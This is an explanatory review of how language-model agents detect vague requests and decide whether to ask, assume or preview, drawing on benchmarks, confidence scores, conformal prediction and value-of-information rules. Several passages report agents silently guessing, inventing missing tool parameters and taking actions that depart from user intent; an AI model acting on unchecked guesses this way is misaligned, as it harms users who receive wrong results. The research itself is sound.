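# How language-model agents clarify vague requests with questions and previews

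## Vague requests and the ways an agent can resolve them

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model carries out tasks by operating other software. It can search files, run code, send messages and buy things. People instruct agents in ordinary language and usually leave something out. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Send the report to the team", which doesn't specify which team or whether to use email or chat. The folder may also hold two versions of the report, and the user may want to read the message before it goes out or may find that tiresome.

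*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model reads the request and any context it has, picks a tool, fills in the tool's parameters and reads the result. Then it calls another tool, asks the user a question, or finishes. The agent has to resolve any vagueness that affects the parameters before it can fill them in. An email tool needs an address, so the agent must choose which team to email before calling it, whether or not it has good grounds for the choice.

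A request is underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't settle which action or result the user wants. This differs from ambiguity in the linguist's sense, which is a property of the words alone. "Send the report to the team" is a complete instruction from a user who has one team and finished one report this morning, but not from a manager with four teams. Because wording alone can't show whether a request is underspecified, counts of vague requests need to be interpreted carefully.

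The best count of vague requests comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 718 opening requests from an earlier release of that collection with 1,229 problem statements from two standard coding benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% contained a statement of the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Rewriting benchmark tasks to match the real requests lowered the success rates of seven models by 6.4 percentage points on average. That loss is real but small compared with the difference in wording. Agents can apparently do without much of what developers leave out, or recover it from the code.

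### What a request can leave out

A request may have several valid readings, each of which would lead to a complete piece of work, or it may lack a fact the agent needs to get the work right. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for the missing fact, while *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both. In the complete version of one *AM-Bench* task, the user asks for a count of the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a suitable summary, which could be a line count or many other things. In the version with missing information, the user identifies the file but doesn't specify what the agent should produce.

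Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-Bench*, add contradiction to the list. Their annotators planted 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks:

- **Missing:** a parser must return a fallback value when it fails, and the specification never names the value.
- **Ambiguous:** a database question concerns "countries in the Middle East", and people draw up that list differently.
- **Contradictory:** a question asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in southern California.

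Of the planted gaps, 42% involved missing information, 36% ambiguity and 22% contradiction. The annotators chose that mix, so it does not show how often each type occurs in real use.

The other common way to sort gaps is by the part of the job they affect. Pu and colleagues identified four categories by studying how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks.

| Gap | Example request | What it leaves open |
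|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | Of what, for whom, how long |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, email or chat |

A six-word request can fall under three of the table's four categories. For example, not knowing which report to send is an input gap, and not knowing whether it may go out unreviewed is a constraint gap.

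Sorting gaps this way is useful because they cause different problems. Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks with five models and four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its context and tool calls). The agents finished 77% of runs when the instructions were complete, but only about 20% when the goal was unclear. Unclear context, which in this study includes inputs, raised the amount of text the agents processed by about 62%, probably because they were comparing candidate sources. Unclear constraints barely changed the completion rate, which was about 75%, but the share of runs that followed the intended rules fell from 98.7% to about 26%. When the request omitted a rule, every finished run broke the intended rules.

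Some of this follows from the design. The study scored agents on rules that nobody had told them, and agents that stopped to ask got no reply, so they usually counted as unfinished. Even so, a missing constraint may go unnoticed, whereas a missing goal tends to stall the work or make the result visibly wrong. For example, a user may realize that a report should not have gone to contractors only after the contractors have read it.

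### The agent's five choices

An agent that meets a gap can look the answer up, assume something silently, state an assumption and proceed, ask, or show a preview.

Looking up a missing detail takes none of the user's time. For example, the agent can check last month's sent mail to see who received the previous report. This works only for facts the agent can access. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for programming. An agent can find out which file needs changing by searching the code, but only the user may be able to tell it how the program should behave. A search can also improve the question that follows. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to return "the shirt I bought last week". The agent should check the order history first, so that it can proceed without asking if there is only one shirt,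 or list the options if there are three.

An agent that makes a silent assumption picks a team and sends without asking. Several studies have found agents acting this way. *AgentAbstain* (2026), in a survey of earlier benchmarks, cites a test in which agents tended to invent missing tool parameters rather than ask for them. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) finds that website-building agents tend to treat incomplete instructions as complete and start building. The agent may often not have detected that anything was missing, but the user receives the same result whether it did or not.

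When an agent guesses a missing detail without telling the user, its answer can still look sound. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions put to deep research agents, which search over many steps and write long reports. The reports met the original need less well, but in the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as reliably as before. Checking the references would therefore not show a user that the report had answered a different question.

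The agent can instead state its assumption, so that the user can catch a mistake: "I have taken 'the team' to mean the six people in product design." Wen and colleagues found that in three of four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. They suggest that agents notice large gaps and overlook small ones, so the comparison does not show that stating assumptions is harmful. They also scored only the first answer, before any reader could have used the stated assumption to correct it. Allowing that correction is the main benefit of stating an assumption, and it depends on the work being reversible. A stated assumption is therefore useful at the top of a research report but of little use in an email that has already been sent.

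An agent can ask the user, who knows what they want. A clarifying question can prevent the mistake altogether, but it stops the work and takes the user's attention. The agent also has to notice that the request is missing something before it can ask.

A preview can reveal a misunderstanding that the agent did not detect. The agent shows a draft, a set of options, a plan or a description of its next action before it commits to anything. If a user asks it to send a report to the team, for example, the preview could be an unsent email with the recipients and attachment filled in. The user can then see that the agent has the wrong team, even if it did not detect that "the team" was ambiguous. When the preview lists intended steps and the agent waits for the user to accept, edit or reject them, it is called a plan approval. Approval is also useful when the request is clear. Chen and colleagues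 include tasks in which it is clear what to buy but the price has gone up, so the agent should check before spending the money.

### Requirements the user has, and requirements still to come

Which of these choices can work depends on whether the user already knows what they want. A hidden requirement is something the user already wants and could state if asked. An emergent requirement is something the user comes to want, or to recognise, only during the task, often after seeing a draft.

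The choice of team is normally a hidden requirement, which the user can supply in a word when the agent asks. But users may form some preferences only after seeing a draft. Suppose the user opens the draft email, notices the salary figures on page three of the report, and decides that the team should get a shorter version. An hour earlier, the user would have sincerely answered no to "Do you have any special requirements?" A sharper question, such as "Should I leave out the salary figures?", might have worked, but it would have done so by giving the user something concrete to react to, as a preview does. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about writing, where asking what tone the user wants fails if the user does not know. Looking things up does not help either, because a preference the user has not yet formed is not recorded in any file.

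Records of real use seldom show whether users had a requirement from the start or formed it after seeing an answer. Wen and colleagues logged three junior researchers for two weeks and found 203 conversations in which the participants reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The participants may have known it already and not bothered to type it, or they may have learned it from the answer, which is plausible for the 37% of those cases where the first question lacked a technical term. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort coding sessions by the user's behaviour, with one label for "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, and another for "mind changers", who redirect the goal midway. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code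 and 8.0% of the other sessions. That label applies only when the goal changes, so it probably misses the smaller wishes that form when someone looks at a draft.

### How researchers test agents on vague requests

In most studies, researchers take a fully specified task from an existing benchmark with automatic scoring and remove some of the details. They give the agent an ask tool, a function it can call during the task to ask the user a question. A second language model, the simulated user, has the missing details and answers the questions. The researchers then compare how often the agent succeeds with the full task, with the shortened task alone, and with the shortened task plus the ask tool. A common measure is pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds.

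Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested models on 500 software issues under three conditions, which they called Full, Hidden and Interaction. Every model did better with interaction than without it, but none matched its own score on the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of that score, but under a prompt that required it to ask questions. Such a result measures how well a model uses answers, not whether it would have asked without being told to.

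Removing a detail is harder than it sounds. Take the age range out of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" and what remains is a perfectly good request for something else. Pu and colleagues therefore have a language model score each detail for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, on a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rank details by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

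They then run agents on each shortened task several times. They label the gap "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed but the end states differ, and "benign" if the agents reliably infer the missing detail. They discard variants that have turned into new tasks. Elfeki and colleagues keep a task only if models pass it at most 5% of the time without the ask tool and at least one model comes near 90% when it has all the answers.

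The simulated user needs limits too, because a talkative one would give the answers away. Chen and colleagues write the user's knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, which is empty when the task is fully specified. The simulated user checks whether the agent's question matches a pair. It gives the answer if there is a match and otherwise deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". Researchers can then see exactly which gaps the agent asked about. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of tasks when it had to get the information from the user, and on 78.1% when it had the information from the start.

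Huang and colleagues do without a simulated user. They estimate what an answer would have been worth with

J′ = (1 − C)J + CF,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 or 0 for whether the run succeeded, and F is the same system's average success on the complete task. A run that asked thus gets the score it would have earned on average with full instructions. This is generous, since it assumes that one question brings back everything missing.

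Two studies compared their shortened requests with real ones. Wen and colleagues asked a language model to tell their shortened requests from questions that people had written, and it was right 58% and 54% of the time in two rounds, close to guessing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a larger difference. Real vague issues contained more code snippets and error messages than the generated ones, so their test is probably harder than real use.

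A deeper limit is that every detail the simulated user has comes from the original task, so somebody had already thought of it and written it down. The design therefore covers hidden requirements well but leaves out almost all emergent ones. The simulated user also replies immediately and never loses patience.

### Origins

In a 1999 study of people planning together, cited in *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), clarification made up 27% of interactions. Also in 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate and the expected costs and benefits, it waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not identify the day, it showed the likely week. Search researchers later studied clarification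 because a query like "dinosaur" can reflect different needs. For *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write clarifying questions and answers for 198 search topics. They found that one ideally chosen question improved the accuracy of the top result by more than 170%. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) used that collection to train a simulated user that could answer new questions. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) studied clarification by large language models. They paired 200 trivia questions with vaguer versions ("Where in England was she born?") and used a language model that could see the exact question to simulate the user. The models they tested rarely asked for clarification, even though they could tell a vague question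 from a clear one with a few examples in the prompt.

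## Detecting that a request is underspecified

A detector of underspecified requests takes a request and the available context, and returns either a yes-or-no judgement or a score for how likely something important is to be missing. It can miss a gap, which leaves the agent to guess, or it can flag a request that was clear enough. Even when it correctly detects a gap, the missing information may not be worth interrupting the user for.

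### Asking the model

The simplest detector is an instruction in the agent's prompt to check for missing information and ask the user for it. A request counts as underspecified if the model asks a question instead of carrying on. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this approach on the software issues in Ambig-SWE. They separately measured how well models detect that an issue is vague, ask useful questions, and use the answers.

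To make the issues vague, the researchers had GPT-4o summarize each one, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out whatever an agent would need to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. To test detection, they gave each agent either a full issue or a summary and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They tried three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate prompt, they told it to check carefully and skip questions only when sure that it had every detail. In the strong prompt, they added that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

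Each cell below gives the share of vague issues where the agent failed to ask, then the share of full issues where it asked needlessly.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
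| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best. It made the right decision 89% of the time under the strong prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama, stronger wording mostly traded misses for false alarms. DeepSeek asked less often as the wording got stronger, and Qwen never asked. When the prompt did not mention questions, the models almost never asked them. These results are poor for such an easy test. The summaries were so much shorter than the full issues that a program could probably have told most of them apart by counting words.

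To evaluate the agents' questions, the researchers converted the information each agent had before and after the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured the distance between them. Qwen, under a prompt that forced it to ask, had the largest distance, 0.179, but it needed about six questions per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.171 with four because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama reached only 0.101, with general questions such as whether any workarounds existed. The measure treats all information as equally useful, so it doesn't reliably show whether the agent learned the one fact that mattered.

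In the third step, Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved 74% more issues when it could question the simulated user than when it couldn't, a rise from roughly 15% of issues to about 27%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracted almost exactly as much information as Haiku but resolved 39.6%, so much of the difference between them came from how they used the answers. DeepSeek depended heavily on being told which files to change. It resolved 13% of issues when the user had given it that information and under 5% otherwise, which was worse than when it asked no questions.

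Haiku would have achieved little of that gain if the prompt had not required it to ask questions. When the neutral prompt let it choose whether to ask, it missed 97% of the vague issues.

All six models are now more than a year old, but newer ones still miss most gaps when they rely on a prompt alone to detect them. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four recent models programming requirements with known gaps and let them ask up to five questions per task. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions on the benchmark's list, although 59% of the questions it asked were on the list. Rewording the prompt is not a general fix. The data company Scale AI tried different written instructions on several coding agents and found that instructions that helped one agent could lower another's performance.

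### Reading the model's confidence

A developer can instead have the model rate its confidence in each action from 0 to 1, and treat a low rating as a reason to ask. Some systems use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, but many commercial services don't expose these.

A low confidence score is hard to interpret because an agent can be unsure for different reasons. In an example from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), a shopping agent may be unsure because the shop stocks many similar products or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a colour or size. More careful searching would help with the similar products, but only the user can supply the missing colour or size.

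A high number can be worse, because the model usually judges its action on the assumption that it has understood the request. If acting on the wrong reading always fails, then

P(success) = P(reading is right) × P(success, given the right reading).

Suppose a manager with two teams asks an agent to email "the team" and is equally likely to mean either one. If the agent chooses the design team and is 95% sure it can email that team correctly, it has a 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% chance of doing what the manager wanted. If it never considered the other team, its confidence score will still be 95%. Changing the threshold for asking a question doesn't help, because the score doesn't account for the interpretation the agent missed.

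InteractComp, a benchmark for search agents, exploits this weakness. According to Atoms, its questions point towards a popular but wrong answer, and only a simulated user knows the details that identify the right one. An agent that searches for the popular answer will find plenty about it, which may well make the agent more confident.

Stated confidence is also too high in general. Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its success rate across five sets of tasks and three ways of prompting. Confidence exceeded the success rate in every case, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points.

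### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Matsnev's remedy is to have the model give two scores at each step. The model writes out its reasoning and then scores how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means that there is one correct reading, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. It then chooses an action and scores its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the prompt requires the model to ask for clarification. The model scores the request first so that it can detect missing information before committing to a reading.

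To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments. In the online shop, the request lost its colours and other options. In the household simulation, it lost the object or the destination, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". The study scored five models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the agent's clarification requests that came on vague tasks) with recall R (the share of vague tasks on which it asked):

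F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With two confidence scores instead of one, F1 averaged over the models rose from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shopping tasks. A baseline that kept the single score in the agent's memory from step to step reached 0.50 and 0.21, respectively.

These gains look less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. Because half the tasks are vague, such an agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two-score method barely beats that F1 on the household tasks and falls well short of it on the shopping tasks, where on average only 49% of its decisions were right. It may do worse on shopping because even a complete shopping request leaves some choices open, which makes it hard to tell from a vague one.

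It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting the score, since some may come from the new prompt's more detailed instructions. The baseline prompts included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The new prompt went further, with instructions to be meticulous, to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, and to ask whenever the score reached the threshold.

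The extra self-assessment also lowered mean task success across all five sets of tasks, from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with two scores. In runs where only the new method failed, Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on the action itself.

### Comparing several guesses

A model's guesses may reveal doubt that its stated confidence does not. Zhang and Choi's IntentSim (2023) was an early method of this kind. The model writes a clarifying question for the request and then answers it several times, as different users might. The program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups:

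H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the question is "Which team?" and, of ten simulated answers, six say product design, three say the whole product department and one says the contractors. The entropy is then about 1.3 bits. If all ten name product design it is 0. The agent asks when the entropy is high.

ClarifyGPT, which Mu and colleagues introduced the same year, applies the idea to programs. The model writes several programs from one request, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. For example, if the request is "remove duplicates from this list" and the input is [a, b, a], a program that keeps the first copy of each item returns [a, b], while one that keeps the last copy returns [b, a]. Because the outputs differ, the system has the model write a question about the difference. If all the outputs match, it proceeds without asking.

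Both methods depend on the model producing more than one interpretation of the request. If the model always picks the wrong team, all ten simulated users will name it and the entropy will be 0. Programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, which looks just like a second interpretation. Fang and colleagues compared ClarifyGPT with plain prompting on 419 programming tasks with known gaps and 80 complete ones. Averaged over four models, ClarifyGPT asked 28% of the listed questions, compared with 19% for plain prompting. But only 17% of the questions ClarifyGPT asked were on the list, compared with 42% for plain prompting.

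CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, starts from possible questions instead of from programs. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists candidate questions over several rounds and writes two plausible answers to each, such as "keep the first copy" and "keep the last copy".
2. It discards questions that don't concern the required behaviour, and those that the request already answers. To call a question answered, it has to cite the text that answers it.
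3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts for an answer only if two of the three programs agree on it, which outvotes a lone bug. The question survives if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
4. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, and after each reply it reconsiders which of the others still need asking.

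This raised the share of listed questions that the agent asked to 38%, and 45% of the questions it asked were on the list. Running the programs filters out some good questions along with the bad. Without that step, the agent using GPT-5-mini asked more of the listed questions (39% instead of 35%), but a smaller share of its questions were on the list (28% instead of 36%). The scoring is also strict, because it counts a sensible question as unnecessary if nobody had put it on the list.

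Even before the five-question limit was applied, CONTRA's surviving candidates covered only half the listed questions. The method also requires a task that the agent can safely try out in several ways, such as a small program it can run in six versions to compare the results. An email doesn't qualify, because the agent would have to send all six versions to find out which one the user objects to.

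### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Every score needs a cut-off, and its value affects performance. When Matsnev raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75, average F1 in the household tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.50, but for one of the five models it rose from 0.72 to 0.88. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that uses past cases to set the cut-off for an error rate the developer chooses in advance.

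KnowNo, a robot-planning system that Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, applied the procedure to language models that decide when to ask for help. For example, a user might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model lists possible actions as multiple-choice options, including "none of these", and the system reads the probability the model assigns to each option.

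The developer first needs N earlier requests for which the right action is known. For each of these, the system calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly. For a chosen error rate ε, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score q. On a new request, the system keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − q. If it keeps exactly one action, the agent carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

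Suppose a developer has 19 earlier requests and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25. With an error rate of 30%, k is 14, and if the 14th smallest score is 0.60, the cut-off rises to 0.40. Now a user asks the agent to send the report to the team, and the model considers three actions:

| Candidate action | Probability | Kept at 10% error | Kept at 30% error |
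|---|---|---|---|
| Email the six product designers | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Email the whole product department | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| Email the designers and the contractors | 0.10 | No | No |

If the developer accepts a 10% error rate, the agent keeps two possible actions, so it asks whether the user means the designers or the whole department. If the developer accepts a 30% error rate, the same model given the same request keeps only one action and sends the email.

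The error rate holds if the new request is of the same kind as the 19 earlier ones. The score of its right action is then equally likely to land in any of 20 positions among the earlier scores. The right action is in the set if its score is no higher than the 18th smallest of the earlier scores, which has a chance of at least 18 in 20. If the set has two members, the system can't drop either action by this rule and still guarantee 90%. If the user always answers correctly when asked, the agent chooses the right action at least 90% of the time.

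The guarantee holds on average over requests, so it doesn't prevent a confident misreading. If the model gives 0.97 to the wrong team, the set has one member and the agent sends the email without asking. Such cases count towards the permitted 10%, but they could all fall on the same user. When confident mistakes are common among the earlier requests, they raise q and lower the cut-off, so more actions stay in the set and the agent asks more often. The guarantee fails if new requests differ from the earlier ones, for instance because the agent has moved to a company where "the team" normally includes contractors.

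A large set of possible actions does not show whether the doubt comes from the request or from the model. A weak model may spread its probability over several actions even when the request is clear, and the user then has to answer a question that a better model would not have needed to ask.

### Giving detection to a separate agent

A model that performs a task while also judging whether the request is clear may do both less well, so some systems divide the work. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested a pair of agents on software issues with details removed. One agent searches and edits the code. The other reads the record so far and decides whether the user should supply missing information. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent told to check for gaps at every turn.

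Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives two further figures from the study, 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one that had the full issue from the start. An automated summary of *Ask or Assume?* attributes the 70.4% instead to an agent that knew the issue was incomplete and had to ask before starting. Edwards and Schuster's abstract says that the pair of agents closed the gap with agents working from full instructions.

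The pair also seems to have mostly refrained from asking where questions would have gained little. According to Vaughan, it asked on 69% of the issues and resolved 76.9% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6% that the agent without questions resolved there. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair again resolved 69.4% overall, but it asked on 87% of issues, with nearly three times as many questions each time. Dividing the work therefore does not by itself limit how much the pair asks.

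The same method looked less effective in Fang and colleagues' tests. Averaged over their four models, adding the second agent raised the share of listed questions that were asked from 19% to 24%, but lowered the share of asked questions that were on the list from 42% to 33%. The two studies measured different things. Edwards and Schuster counted resolved issues, and every issue was missing details, so extra questions were unlikely to count against the pair of agents. Fang and colleagues included complete requirements and counted every unneeded question.

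The separate detector can also be a smaller, trained model. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant in which a classifier first labels each prompt as clear or unclear. Unclear prompts go to a second model trained to write clarifying questions, and clear ones go straight to code generation. Such a filter is fast, but if its only input is the prompt, it can't detect ambiguity that depends on other facts, such as the user having four teams.

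She and colleagues place their checker, ProvenanceGuard, later in the process, after the agent has chosen a tool but before the tool runs. It checks whether the choice of tool and each parameter can be traced to the request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. It then checks whether the proposed action reflects the only reading that this evidence supports. If a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent decides to pay it, the checker should object, because rejecting the request would fit the instruction equally well. Because the checker ignores the agent's confidence, it is the most direct way to catch a confident misreading.

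Across 11 models, ProvenanceGuard wrongly passed 2.1% of actions that departed from the user's intent on one benchmark, while a language model that simply judged whether each action was acceptable passed 44.3%. On a second benchmark, of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard wrongly passed 18.7% and the simpler judge 32.4%, and they interrupted 13% and 31% of successful runs, respectively. The errors counted include wrong tools and invented parameters as well as unjustified interpretations of the request, so these figures don't show how well ProvenanceGuard detects vague requests alone. ProvenanceGuard is itself a language model and may miss the same alternative interpretation that the agent missed.

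## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An agent that has detected a gap in a request still has to decide whether to ask about it. Decision theory measures the possible outcomes and the burden of asking on a single scale. The value of information is how much better the outcome is expected to be if the agent learns the answer before acting instead of acting now. A question is worth asking if this value is greater than the burden on the user. The agent's confidence alone isn't enough to decide, because it doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be or how burdensome a question would be.

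### The rule

The agent starts with a list of things the user might want. Call one of these possibilities θ, and let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives it. The utility U(θ, a) is a number for how good the result would be if the user wants θ and the agent takes action a. The expected utility of an action is its average utility over the list, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

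EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An agent that acts now should take the action with the highest expected utility, so acting now is worth

V(b) = max EU(a | b), taken over all the available actions.

Suppose the agent asks a question q instead and the user gives answer y. The agent revises its probabilities to b_y and takes the best action under those, which is worth V(b_y). It doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

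V_after(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y).

If the question costs the user c, its net value is

V_after(q) − V(b) − c.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

Asking a free question can't make an agent's results worse on average, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that revises its probabilities correctly. It also shows that the agent gains nothing from asking if it would take the same action whatever the answer. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* include a related theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than acting now if the evidence might change the decision.

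### A worked illustration

In this example with invented numbers, an agent has to send a report containing salary figures to one of two teams. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning team A and 0.3 to team B. Sending the report to the right team is worth 10, and sending it to the wrong one is worth −20. Asking the user which team they mean subtracts 1, and the user always answers correctly.

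- Acting now yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- Asking yields 10 − 1 = 9.

If the document is instead a newsletter, a mistake still yields 8, because the wrong team won't mind getting it and the user can forward it. Acting now yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, while asking still yields 9, so the agent should send the email even though it is just as unsure as before.

The break-even confidence follows from setting the two options equal. If the likelier team has probability p, the right team is worth R and the wrong one W, acting yields pR + (1 − p)W and asking yields R − c. These are equal when

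p = 1 − c / (R − W).

The threshold is 1 − 1/30, or about 97%, for the salary report and 1 − 1/2, or 50%, for the newsletter. No single threshold suits both. If the agent used 97% for everything, it would ask the user unnecessarily about nearly every newsletter. With a 50% threshold it would never ask, since the likelier of two teams always has a probability of at least 50%, and it would send many salary reports to the wrong people. An 80% threshold leads to both kinds of mistake, because the agent would ask about a newsletter when it is 70% sure and send a salary report without asking when it is 90% sure.

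The agent could also show a preview of the unsent email. Suppose that this costs 1 as well, that the user notices a wrong team 80% of the time, and that correcting it is free. For the salary report, the preview yields

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20)) − 1 = 7.2.

| | Act now | Ask | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary report | 1 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Newsletter | 9.4 | 9 | 8.9 |

For the salary report, the preview is far better than a guess but worse than a question, because the user misses one in five wrong addresses. The comparison is biased toward the question, though, because it assumes the agent already knows what to ask.

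### Where the rule comes from

The mathematics is much older than language models. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces it to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments by how much they reduce expected loss. Lindley then measured them by how much uncertainty they remove instead. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out how to decide whether more evidence is worth acquiring before a decision. Howard's *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966.

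Horvitz applied this reasoning to software assistants in LookOut, a 1999 scheduling program. LookOut can wait, ask or act, and a designer gives each option one utility for when the user wants help and another for when the user doesn't. Each option's expected utility then plots as a straight line against the probability that the user wants help. The lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut waits when the probability is below the lower threshold, asks when it is between the two, and acts when it is above the higher one.

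The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Unwanted help is more annoying to a user who is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing, so LookOut should act at a lower probability. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz assigned a utility to asking instead of calculating it from how much the answer would improve the decision. That works when the only question is whether the user wants the service, but it doesn't help an agent choose between several questions.

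Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, took up that choice. They give the example of someone on a help forum who is struggling to configure Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking for the make of the wifi card is unlikely to produce anything useful. Asking whether the person has one exact version of the system will probably get a "no", which hardly helps. Asking which version they have is better, because most of the likely answers would be useful. Rao and Daumé therefore score a question by the average usefulness of its answers:

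value(q) = Σ P(answer | post, q) × U(post + answer).

Researchers collected 77,097 forum posts, each with a question that another user had asked and the answer it received, and trained a neural network on 61,678 of them. For a new post, the program ranks ten candidate questions taken from similar posts. Two experts judged the candidates for each of 500 test posts. The program's top-ranked question was one that at least one expert had picked as the best for 27.7% of the posts, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't average over answers and 17.5% for a random order. When the researchers removed the question that a user had actually asked from the candidates, the neural networks no longer differed significantly.

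The formula leaves out V(b) and the cost of asking. This doesn't affect the ranking if all the questions cost the same, but without those terms the program can't determine when to ask nothing. Its utility also measures how complete the post becomes, which is weak evidence of what would happen if someone acted on it.

### Why information gain ignores the stakes

Lindley's measure, now usually called information gain, is popular because it needs no utilities. It is the expected fall in the entropy H of the agent's beliefs:

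IG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y | q) H(b_y).

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses information gain to choose questions that split the candidate solutions into groups, one for each answer. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models respond to a request before and after a simulated reply, picks the question that most reduces the entropy of their responses, and uses these choices as training data. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) looks several questions ahead and also scores each one by information gain. For a yes-or-no question, that score is highest when the two answers divide the remaining possibilities evenly.

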